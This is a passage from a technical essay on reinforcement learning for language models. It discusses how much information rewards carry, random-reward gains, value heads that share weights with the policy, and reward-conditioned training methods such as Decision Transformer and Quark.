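A collapsed model is also harder to train on a new task. Petrenko and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps, and also in the reverse order. In both cases, models that had lost their entropy under GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those trained with REPO continued to explore and did much better. Within a single task, higher entropy over the whole run was associated with better final accuracy, but a difference in entropy only in the last steps had little effect. This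 fits Li and colleagues' finding that the best schedule lets entropy fall gradually, since a policy benefits from exploring alternatives mainly while it still has time to learn from them.

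## How much a model can learn about the reward through the weight

Even a policy that has kept its entropy gets only one new number per answer, however long the answer is. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines, 2025) argues that this limits how much a model can learn about the reward function from an update.

### One bit per answer

Imagine an observer who knows the policy's parameters and the whole history of training, but not the reward function $F$. The update from one answer is $g = A\,S$, where $S$ is the sum of the answer's log-probability gradients and $A$ is its advantage. What the update tells the observer about $F$ obeys

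$$I(g; F) \;\le\; I\big((S, A); F\big) \;=\; I(A; F \mid S) \;\le\; H(A)$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, the average number of bits learned about one quantity by observing another. One bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers. $H(A)$ is the entropy of the advantage, also in bits.

The first inequality holds because the trainer computes $g$ from $S$ and $A$, and a calculation cannot add information that its inputs lack. The equality holds because $S$ alone contains no information about $F$. The policy wrote the answer before it was scored, so $S$ would be the same under any reward function. The last inequality holds because a number cannot carry more information than its entropy.

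When the reward is 0 or 1, its entropy is at most one bit, reached when the policy is right half the time. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10%, to 0.08 at 1%, and to zero if the policy never succeeds. A critic gives every token its own weight but does not raise this limit, because its predictions come from earlier rewards, which the observer already knows. The final reward is still the only new information.

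The actual amount is often lower. Suppose the observer knows that the checker for "What is 17 × 24?" accepts either 408 or 398, and that the two are equally likely. If the first of eight answers is 408 or 398, its reward shows which one the checker accepts, and the other seven rewards add no information.

A demonstration provides far more information. Text usually contains about one bit per token for a language model, so a demonstration of 1,000 tokens contains roughly 1,000 bits. A model needs all of them to memorise the demonstration, but Thinking Machines notes that it needs fewer to learn what generalises. The company also limits its claim to policy gradients. A method that learned to predict how its environment responds could learn more from the same episode.

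### Adapters with few parameters

If training conveys so little about the reward, a small change to the model should be able to hold it. LoRA, a common way to make such changes, freezes the model and adds to each of its matrices $W$ the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Only $B$ and $A$ are trained, and together they form an adapter. At rank 1, the smallest setting, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row.

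Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each. At one bit per answer, the rewards supplied at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters, and earlier research suggests that each can store about two bits, so the adapter should have enough capacity. It reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million answers, or 5.3 million bits by the same count, and Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that result too.

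However, an adapter with so much spare room is a weak test of the limit. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller one in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method keeps the main directions of each matrix fixed and trains a short list of numbers that set how random changes to those directions are combined. Many matrices can share one list. With GRPO on 7,500 school mathematics problems, training 13 numbers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with adapters of the same sizes reached only 83% and 84%.

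The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The training run made three passes over the problems, with four answers per problem each time, so its 90,000 rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. The improvement needed at most about 0.2% of that.

The starting score probably exaggerates the improvement. Another table in the same paper lists scores on this benchmark of 88.2% before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. The average over six benchmarks, most of them harder, is more convincing. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest this may be because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

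They explain the gap between the two training methods by what the model must store under each. A demonstration does not indicate which of its features matter, so in supervised training the model must store them all. In reinforcement learning, features that help correlate with the reward, while the rest average out over fresh samples. This is plausible, but the experiment changes both the training method and the source of the text, because the model did not write the demonstrations. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers would have been a fairer comparison.

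### Examples stored by supervised training and GRPO

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured the stored information directly. They trained the same 2.2-million-parameter adapter on a half-billion-parameter model, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO. Both methods made three passes over 2,000 prompts, and GRPO sampled eight answers per prompt on each pass.

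The measure is the number of bits needed to encode an answer using the model's predictions, which is $-\log_2$ of the answer's probability. An answer with a probability of one quarter takes two bits. Training reduces this number partly by teaching the task, which also reduces it on unseen examples. Tan and colleagues therefore took the difference between the reductions on training and unseen examples, and subtracted from it the same difference for adapters trained on other problems.

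One task was three-digit addition, which the model already got right 77% of the time. The other was reading a field from a personnel record in the prompt. Among the records, the team planted secrets that appeared only in the target answers, such as a particular user's code, "49".

| Measure | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen additions | 93.5–96.0% | 94.0% |
| Bits specific to the 2,000 training additions | about 193 | about 57 |
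| Share of two-digit secrets' bits stored | 92% | 0% |
| Share of eight-digit secrets' bits stored | 60% | 0% |

The three-to-one ratio on addition is approximate because the correction for the supervised adapters varied by 36 bits between runs. The difference on secrets is much clearer. GRPO never sampled any of the eight-digit numbers. It made 1,536 guesses for a two-digit secret that appeared 64 times in the data, and between 0 and 10 of them were right.

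The one-bit limit does not fully explain this failure. A two-digit code contains 6.6 bits, and someone who tried each code in turn would find it within 100 guesses. GRPO cannot search this way. It made 1,536 guesses in 192 groups of eight, and at least 182 of those groups contained no right answer, so every advantage in them was zero. The rewards ruled out many codes, but the update did not use that information.

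"None" is also slightly too strong. The average number of bits needed to encode one of these secrets fell from 9.1 to 8.9. The fall was larger for secrets the policy had guessed more often, and was 0.48 bits for one it had guessed ten times. Under this measure, a secret counts as stored only once it takes fewer bits to encode than the 6.6 needed under a uniform guess.

GRPO did store something about the additions because the limit applies only to information about the reward function. The information about the digits comes from the policy's own sampled answer, which the log-probability gradient contains in full. If the policy often writes the right sum, the reward only has to mark it as right, and the update then raises the probability of every digit. The savings are small because an answer that already has a probability of 0.77 takes only 0.38 bits to encode, and training can save no more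 than that.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a language model within a few hundred steps, which seems odd if each answer supplies at most one bit. One explanation is that every bit of the reward concerns success at the task. Supervised training supplies many bits, but most concern incidental choices of wording, and their gradients can outweigh those of the few that matter for the task. After pretraining, the model may also need only a few bits of the right information to behave much better.

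The second half of this explanation has good support. Besides the 13-parameter result, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that involves no training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4% of the problems in the standard test MATH-500. When it was made to begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", it solved 64.4%, although it could not run code, so switching from one existing habit to another added 15 points. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so the switch helps only a model that has a good habit to switch to. By contrast, GRPO failed to teach the secrets, which were facts that the model did not have.

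The first half is less convincing because, even if the reward depends only on success, it multiplies the gradient of every token in the answer, including the incidental ones. A single update is therefore as noisy as a supervised step on the same answer. With 0/1 rewards and no baseline, a policy-gradient update also points in the same direction as fine-tuning on the model's own successes, so a cleaner signal cannot explain why policy gradients beat repeated fine-tuning of that kind, although some accounts say it does.

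A sharper test is to train a model with a reward that carries no information. If models improve because of the information in the reward, this model should not improve.

### Random rewards

Suppose a coin flip decides each answer's reward. The weight then has nothing to do with the text, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[\hat A]\;\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

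The first factor is zero because the advantages in a group sum to zero, and the second is zero by the baseline argument. Later steps on the same batch introduce probability ratios, but without clipping the average stays zero as long as the trainer uses each answer only once. On a second pass, the parameters would already depend on that answer's coin flip.

The policy can change even when the average is zero. Each step makes some sampled tokens more likely and others less likely, so the parameters take a random walk, and one run can end far from its starting point.

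Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using coin-flip rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Rewarding selected wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. Random rewards given with other probabilities, even one in a thousand, also produced large gains. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. The gains on Qwen also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff.

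The team traced much of the improvement to the model writing Python more often. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If both accuracies stayed the same, that shift would add about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. The model must also have improved in other ways, and Shao and colleagues mention less repetition as one possibility.

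The low starting score matters here too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a training method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

### The dispute over clipping

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping makes random rewards favour outputs the model already tends to produce. When a token's probability ratio is above the upper bound, clipping removes the updates that would raise its probability but keeps those that would lower it, so the average update is no longer zero. Rare tokens reach that bound soonest, so their probabilities are pushed back down more often. This is consistent with the fall in entropy that Park and colleagues found under random rewards.

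When the team removed clipping, the average gain disappeared, although individual runs still rose or fell sharply. Two of their three ways of removing it also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight, which weakens the comparison.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained the same model on random rewards with four algorithms. Accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL (a method that fits the policy by regression) but changed considerably under PPO and GRPO. GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not. The researchers attribute this drift to clipping and normalisation together. Normalisation alone cannot create an average drift here, because dividing random advantages by their standard deviation leaves their mean at zero.

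Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the unclipped part averages to zero. Its cumulative effect therefore grows only with the square root of the number of steps, while the effect of a steady bias grows in proportion to the number of steps. A bias one seventeenth as large would have an equal effect after about 300 steps.

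Their experiments are better evidence. Runs without clipping often improved, while some with clipping got worse. Entropy rose without clipping and fell with it, but accuracy could improve in either case, so a loss of entropy cannot be the general cause of the improvement. The effect is not unique to Qwen, since a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 also improved without clipping, from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before its gradients exploded.

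Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If $n$ of $G$ answers are right, the right answers lose, on average, a total of $n(G-n)/G$ in centred reward compared with what a correct checker would have given them. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, but it is also 1.75 when only 2 are right. In every case, the right answers' centred reward under random rewards averages zero. The formula explains why random rewards are worse than correct ones and why strong models train more smoothly, but not why accuracy rises.

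### The model's part in the gains

Some of the gain may come from recall. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the models could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The review considers the cause of the random-reward gains an open question. *Mirage or Method?* emphasizes ability more than recall, and finds that such odd results depend on whether the model can already solve the task within several attempts.

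Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on freshly generated arithmetic problems, so leaked test questions cannot explain those gains. They took two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more specialised data. Each version generated a set of answers, and the team trained each version separately on each set, with identical random rewards. Each row of the table covers 16 runs.

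| Answers written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain (points) | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same text and the same coin flips, so the quality of the answers cannot fully explain the gains. The gains were also uneven across runs, which the means don't show. In the second row, the best run rose by 66.5 points, while the other 15 rose by only about 0.4 points on average.

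This unevenness suggests how an update that averages to zero can still raise average accuracy. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5. If some directions in parameter space lead to much better behavior, a few random walks that go in those directions will raise the average more than the others can lower it.

The prompt matters as well. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, no run ever scored above 23%.

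## Value heads that share weights with the policy

A separate critic network affects the policy only through the advantages. If the value head is instead part of the policy network, training it to reduce its prediction error can also change the layers that produce the policy's tokens.

### The combined loss

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the value head is a single linear layer:

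$$V_t = w^\top h_t + b$$

Here $h_t$ stands for the final layer's activations just before token $t$, and $w$ and $b$ are the head's own parameters. When the network has this head beside the layer that produces the logits, the trainer minimises one loss for both. On the first step after sampling, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \Big[-\hat A_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) + c\,(V_t - R)^2\Big]$$

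The coefficient $c$ sets how much the prediction error counts. The trainer treats $\hat A_t$ as a fixed number, even though it used the head's predictions to compute it. Differentiating with respect to the shared parameters $\theta$ and reversing the sign gives the direction of the update:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \Big[\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) + 2c\,(R - V_t)\,\nabla_\theta V_t\Big], \qquad \nabla_\theta V_t = \Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} w$$

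The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. In the second, the reward is a target, and the update changes the shared layers to bring the prediction closer to it. This term also multiplies a gradient by a number, but it uses the gradient of the prediction. The sampled token $y_t$ does not appear in that gradient, because the head predicts from the text before the token. The gradient claim therefore fails, but the input claim still holds because neither the reward nor the prediction becomes part of the text.

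An example shows how the second term can change the policy. Suppose the final layer has two activations, 0.6 and 1.0, which also serve as the logits of tokens A and B. The value head predicts half of the first activation, or 0.3. The policy samples B, and the answer earns a reward of 1. With $c = 1$ and a step of size 1, the value term alone raises the first activation by 0.7. This raises A's probability from 0.40 to 0.57, even though the policy sampled B.

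With an advantage of 0.7, the policy term alone would raise B's probability from 0.60 to 0.72. Both terms together lower it to 0.57, even though B is in the rewarded answer. With $c = 0.1$, B's probability still rises to 0.71.

The conflict depends on which activations the head uses. If the head used the second activation, the value term would raise B's probability, and if it weighted both activations equally, the probabilities would not change. The value term still updates the shared weights when PPO's clipping has removed every token's policy gradient, unless the trainer also clips the value loss.

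### Three designs

The effect of a critic on the policy's parameters depends on where the gradient of its prediction error stops.

| Design | Parameters that the value loss changes | Route from reward to policy parameters | Gradient claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | The critic's | Weights on tokens | Holds |
| Shared network, value gradients flow | The head's and the shared layers' | Weights on tokens, and prediction error | Fails |
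| Shared network, activations detached | The head's | Weights on tokens | Holds |

When the activations are detached, the value head still receives them, but backpropagation treats them as constants, so $\nabla_\theta V_t$ in the formula above is zero for the shared layers. The written loss can look the same in the second and third designs, so checking the gradient claim requires knowing both which terms the program adds and where it stops gradients.

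In a variant of the first design, the trainer freezes one large network and adds two small adapters, one for the policy and one for the critic. The policy and critic then share most of their parameters, but the shared ones never change during reinforcement learning, so the reward still acts only as a weight.

### The exchange under Ringer's post

In the comments on Ringer's post, one reader pointed out that methods such as PPO add a value function, which learns from the rewards directly. Ringer replied that this changes nothing for the policy network, which still observes only its environment and acts. PPO uses advantages only afterwards, to rate the actions. Another commenter objected that actors and critics commonly share parameters, so the critic passes gradients learned from the reward to the actor, and that for most practical purposes this gives the actor all the information it needs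 about the reward.

Ringer defends the input claim and is right about it in all three designs. The objection, however, concerns the gradient claim and holds for the second design. Ringer's reply does not address this objection, because the value loss acts in the same later phase that Ringer assigns to the advantages.

The objection is still too strong. Sharing parameters is not sufficient, since detaching the activations passed to the value head blocks its gradient from reaching the shared layers. "All the information it needs" is also an overstatement, because the prediction error and the advantage come from the same reward. With a reward of 0 or 1, the whole update can still carry at most one bit of information about the reward function. Through the second route, that bit trains the shared layers to predict success, in addition to making sampled tokens more or less likely. But a head can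 learn to predict success, for example that the policy usually gets multiplication questions right, without the network representing what the checker accepts.

### Shared networks in language-model training

Sharing weights between the policy and the value function was more common in early work on language models than in later work. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a shared network to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) compared that design with two separate networks and adopted the separate ones. The stated reason is that updates to the value function could otherwise partially destroy the pretrained policy early in training.

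The danger to the shared layers is greatest early in training, because a new value head makes large errors that repeatedly push those layers in the same direction. Once the head predicts the average reward correctly, its errors at a given point in the text average to zero and mainly add noise to the gradient.

Another advantage of separate networks is that the value function can start as a copy of the reward model while the policy starts from the fine-tuned language model. Lambert writes that InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, made this the standard, and that the open model Tülu 3 reused it. According to *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), starting this way can greatly improve the first gradients the policy receives.

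Ziegler and colleagues also tried to put the policy and the reward model in one network, partly to keep the reward model strong enough that the policy could not exploit it. Several attempts failed. They had at most 60,000 human judgements for the reward model but 2 million episodes for the policy, so the reward model had to go through its data many times to keep up, and it overfitted.

Researchers continued to share weights where memory was the main concern. *CRYSTAL* (Liu, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2023) used one network as policy, reward model and value model to save memory and time. When asked what comes from cows, for example, the model first writes a relevant fact, such as that cows produce milk, and then chooses an answer. The reward depends on how much the fact increases the network's own preference for the correct answer. PPO trains the network to write these facts, using a value head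 on the same network. The trained versions, which had up to 11 billion parameters, beat models trained to answer directly by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of the shared value head.

*Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses predicted reward as a target for the policy's probabilities as well as for the shared layers. It adds a value head to a 7-billion-parameter model and first trains the model to imitate solutions and predict rewards at the same time. The second stage trains on pairs of steps, one better than the other, and is a form of preference optimisation rather than a policy gradient. One term in its loss trains the policy to match the head's predictions. If the head rates two steps 0.8 and 0.3, and the method's scale parameter is 0.1, this term alone would raise the odds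 of the better step by a factor of $e^{5}$, or about 148, relative to the reference model.

The value head can also help during generation, when its reward predictions are used to select which of several candidate steps to continue. These predictions then affect the finished text, even though the model never receives them as tokens.

### Measured effects on the policy

*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared one adapter shared by the policy and critic with two separate adapters on the same frozen network. The table gives Llama 7B win rates against the other methods in the study, as judged by GPT-4.

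| Task | Before PPO | One shared adapter | Two adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 48.5% | 50.4% | 54.1% |
| Assistant dialogue | 49.7% | 52.1% | 51.0% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 42.6% | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| Answering Stack Exchange questions | 53.2% | 40.4% | 55.4% |
| Average | 48.5% | 46.5% | 55.5% |

On average, PPO made the model slightly worse with a shared adapter and better with two. With a smaller model, OPT 1.3B, the averages were 47.5% with the shared adapter and 52.3% with two. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that combining the policy and critic makes PPO more unstable. The shared adapter reduced the memory for model parameters only from 15.9 to 14.3 gigabytes and the time per sample only from 6.5 to 5.0 seconds.

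Nearly all of the gap for Llama comes from two of the four tasks. On Stack Exchange, the model with the shared adapter learned to repeat its answers, but so did an ordinary PPO model with separate networks, so sharing cannot be the only cause. A shared adapter also has half as many trainable parameters as two separate ones, which may explain some of the gap.

The version with two adapters satisfies the gradient claim during PPO, but human preferences had already shaped the policy's layers as prediction targets. Before PPO, the team trained the underlying network both to imitate answers and to predict which answer people prefer. This joint training barely changed Llama's win rate (48.5%, against 48.6% with ordinary fine-tuning) but lowered OPT's from 49.1% to 43.5%.

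*Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) found a larger gap with a 770-million-parameter model. The method learns a policy and a value function from a fixed set of answers and rewards. The trained model won 76.6% of comparisons with its starting point when the policy and value function used separate networks, but only 55.5% when they shared one. However, the shared network used the policy's logits as its value outputs, and a separate value head would probably do less harm. Neither experiment tested a shared network with detached activations, which would show how much of the damage comes from the value gradients.

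### Current practice

Current training libraries mostly keep the value model separate from the policy. In NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, the value model is a second language model with its own loss and optimiser, and the trainer updates it before the policy. The two models can use the same processors because the software moves the value model out of their memory when it is idle, which weakens the old argument for sharing weights. The library can also train the value model alone for the first few steps so that its early errors do not distort the advantages.

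Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, which the company now lists as experimental, likewise takes a separate value model. The *TRL documentation* also describes a class that puts a value head on the language model itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* says value heads often share the policy's network, but both libraries' PPO trainers follow the separate design that Kazemnejad and colleagues call typical.

Recent research on critics has also kept value training separate from the policy. In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train the value model before policy training instead of alongside it. The "shared head" in Wang and colleagues' TPPO joins two outputs of the critic, not the critic and the policy. Wen and colleagues' method is an exception because the policy model is its own critic, so any training that improves its scoring also changes the policy. GRPO and similar methods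 have no value function that could share weights with the policy.

*ADAPT* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, October 2026), a system for robots that navigate dark factories by sound and depth, uses the detached design. Its policy chooses between moving forward, turning left, turning right and stopping. The value head reads the same activations as the policy, to avoid running a second copy of a large multimodal network. The value head's gradients stop at those activations, to keep the value loss from interfering with the policy, particularly while the critic is still learning the scale of the rewards.

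ADAPT's value head, unlike its policy, also receives the fraction of the robot's 100 allowed actions still remaining. The same sounds and depths can lead to different expected rewards early and late in an attempt, so the head needs this number to predict well. Because of the detachment, training the head to use this number does not change the policy's layers.

### Expected reward in the policy's activations

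A policy might represent its expected reward even if no value loss trained it to. Researchers can look for this representation with a probe, a small model that learns to predict the reward from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. A detached value head is essentially a probe that runs during training. If ADAPT's head predicts well, much of the information it needs must already be in the shared activations, although the head has several layers and may compute part of the prediction itself.

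Indirect evidence suggests that language models carry some information of this kind. Jin and colleagues found a gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, which must come from the activations, since the network computes its probabilities from them. GRPO narrowed this gap, which suggests that training with rewards does not automatically make the information clearer.

Work on other kinds of agents suggests that a policy may also keep less information about value when it is trained without a value loss. Garcin and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that separate actors and critics specialise. The actor's representation tends to contain information relevant to choosing actions, and the critic's tends to contain information about value and how the environment changes. The value-like signal that Asadulaev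 and colleagues describe, by contrast, appears in the gradients during the backward pass and may not correspond to anything a probe could read while the model generates text.

A successful probe would show that a network can represent expected reward without being trained to predict it, but this would not refute the gradient claim. Pretraining on text about right and wrong answers could create a representation of likely success, and ordinary policy gradients could strengthen that representation if it helped the model produce rewarded tokens. Researchers would need to compare probes on the same model before and after reinforcement learning to find out whether the training had contributed.

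The probe would also need harder tests than average accuracy. It could score well by recognising easy problems, as the critics in *VinePPO* did, so it should be tested on comparing different steps in solutions to the same problem. Only problems that the checker marks incorrectly could show whether the probe predicts correctness or the checker's approval. Even if the model clearly represents expected reward, that representation might not affect its choices. Researchers could test this by shifting the activations in the direction the probe uses and checking whether the model's answers change.

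## Reward scores given to the model as input

Reward-conditioned training includes the reward in the model's input text, whereas the methods described so far use it only as a weight. The trainer labels each output with its score and trains the model to produce that output given the label. The user then supplies a high label to ask for a high-scoring output.

### The objective beside REINFORCE

Let $c(R)$ be the label for a reward $R$, such as the words "score: 1" at the end of the prompt. Over a collection of scored answers, reward-conditioned training maximises

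$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi_\theta\big(y \mid x, c(R)\big)$$

One answer contributes this to a REINFORCE update:

$$(R-b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and this to a reward-conditioned update:

$$1 \cdot \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(y_t \mid x, c(R), y_{<t}\big)$$

The standard policy gradient and the gradient used in reward-conditioned training are both sums of log-probability gradients. Reward-conditioned training gives the reward to the model as input instead of using it to weight those gradients.

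| | REINFORCE | Reward-conditioned training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on each token | Reward minus baseline | 1 |
| Text before the token | Prompt and answer so far | The same, plus the label |
| Source of the answers | The current policy | Any scored collection |
| Effect of a bad answer | Less likely, if its weight is negative | More likely after a low label |

In the multiplication example, the trainer puts "score: 1" before the six answers of 408 and "score: 0" before the two answers of 398. The model learns 398 as an example of an answer that scores 0. No update directly lowers the probability of 398; its probability after "score: 1" falls only because the probability of 408 rises.

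The gradient claim fails here because the reward changes the parameters by changing the context in which the trainer computes each gradient. The input claim requires a distinction between training and use. During training, the network receives the true score of an answer that it is processing but not generating. During use, it receives a requested score while it generates an answer, but the answer may not earn that score, as when the model receives "score: 1" and still writes 398.

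Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the policy that this training reaches with unlimited data. If $\mu$ is the policy that produced the data and $g$ is the requested reward, then

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \mu(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\mu(g \mid s, a)}{P_\mu(g \mid s)}$$

With rewards of 0 or 1 and a request for 1, the fraction is the chance of success after the token divided by the chance before it. This equals $1 + A/V$, where $A$ is the token's expected advantage and $V$ is the value before it. The label therefore raises the probability of the same tokens as a policy gradient would, but by a fixed factor, whereas training can repeat a policy-gradient step. The result is exactly the distribution of the old policy's successful answers, which fine-tuning on those answers alone would also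 produce. Keeping the failures helps only if the network learns something from them that carries over to the high label.

### From commands to Decision Transformer

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed treating rewards as inputs that define a task, using commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time". Any stretch of past behaviour can become a training example when labelled with the reward it collected. A record of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such stretches, so even a poor run yields many correct examples of how to earn a particular amount of reward.

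*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to games and simulated robots, using the same type of network as language models. At each step, the network receives the reward still to be earned, then the current state, and predicts an action. The software subtracts each reward received from the target. If the target is 10 and the agent earns 3, the next input is 7, so the network can also infer the reward just earned from the drop in the target. In the comments on his post, Ringer granted that a Decision Transformer does "get" reward, since reward is explicitly an input, though he thought of such systems as generative models rather than as agents that want reward.

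On nine datasets from three simulated walking robots, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on a scale where 100 is expert performance. A leading value-based method averaged 63.9, and plain imitation of all the data averaged 46.4. Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the best-scoring data, which worked about as well as using the labels when data were plentiful, as the formula above suggests. The transformer itself may matter little, since *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a much smaller network without a transformer matched Decision Transformer on most of these tasks when it received the same kind of label.

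### Studies on language models

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used reward labels to make GPT-2 less toxic. Their method repeats three steps. First, the model generates continuations of prompts known to provoke offensive text, and a commercial classifier scores them. Second, the program sorts all continuations so far by score and divides them into five equal groups, each with its own label token. Third, the model trains on samples from all five groups, with each sample's label in the input, under a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the original. In later rounds, the model generates continuations with the top label in its input.

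Because the labels are ranks, some examples always carry the top label, and the score needed for it rises as the model improves. Training used 85,000 prompts, and testing used 10,000 others, with 25 continuations each. In the table, perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under a larger model, so lower values indicate more fluent text.

| Model | Average toxicity of the worst continuation | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
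|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |

Quark beat PPO slightly on toxicity and more clearly on fluency. Human raters preferred the two equally often on these prompts, at 12% each, although Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark's text less toxic than that of every other method. On a separate set of story prompts, raters preferred Quark more often, 15% to 8%. The two methods also compute the KL penalty differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of moving the reward into the input.

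Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, come closer to isolating it. They trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens and scored each sentence or line of the training text. They gave one version a marker for "good" or "bad" before each segment. For another, they multiplied each segment's log-probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how much it matters. For others, they dropped low-scoring documents or trained the model to make bad segments less likely.

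The good and bad markers cut the average toxicity of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. All the methods reduced undesirable content, but only the markers gave one of the best available trade-offs between clean output and general ability on all three tasks (toxicity, private information and Python style), though filtering gave cleaner Python. Because the exponential weight is always positive, the experiment compared the markers with weaker imitation of bad text, not with a policy gradient that uses negative weights.

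*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single score with several. A model trained on human ratings labels each answer from 0 to 9 for attributes such as quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity, and a second model learns to write answers given the labels. The second model then writes new answers with quality set to 9. The team labels these answers with their actual scores before training on them, so that an answer scoring below 9 is not used as an example of a 9.

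A 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model, with quality and helpfulness set to 9 and all other attributes set to 0, scored 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's total on 80 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The two models differ in much more than their training method, so this result shows that the approach was competitive at the time but not that using labels works better than reinforcement learning. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original method does not force answers to match the requested scores. The paper's revised method samples several answers and trains the model towards the distribution that a reward model implies for each request.

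The text that follows a label can also weaken its effect. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable by Design* that an ordinary model infers what kind of document it is in from the words so far, so whoever writes those words can change that inference. Their 3-billion-parameter model receives labels through a separate encoder that the text cannot alter. The labels describe features of the upcoming passage, not rewards. The model followed them better than comparable open models did under adversarial prompts, which suggests that a reward label placed among ordinary text might be easier to override.

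### Unseen labels and lucky outcomes

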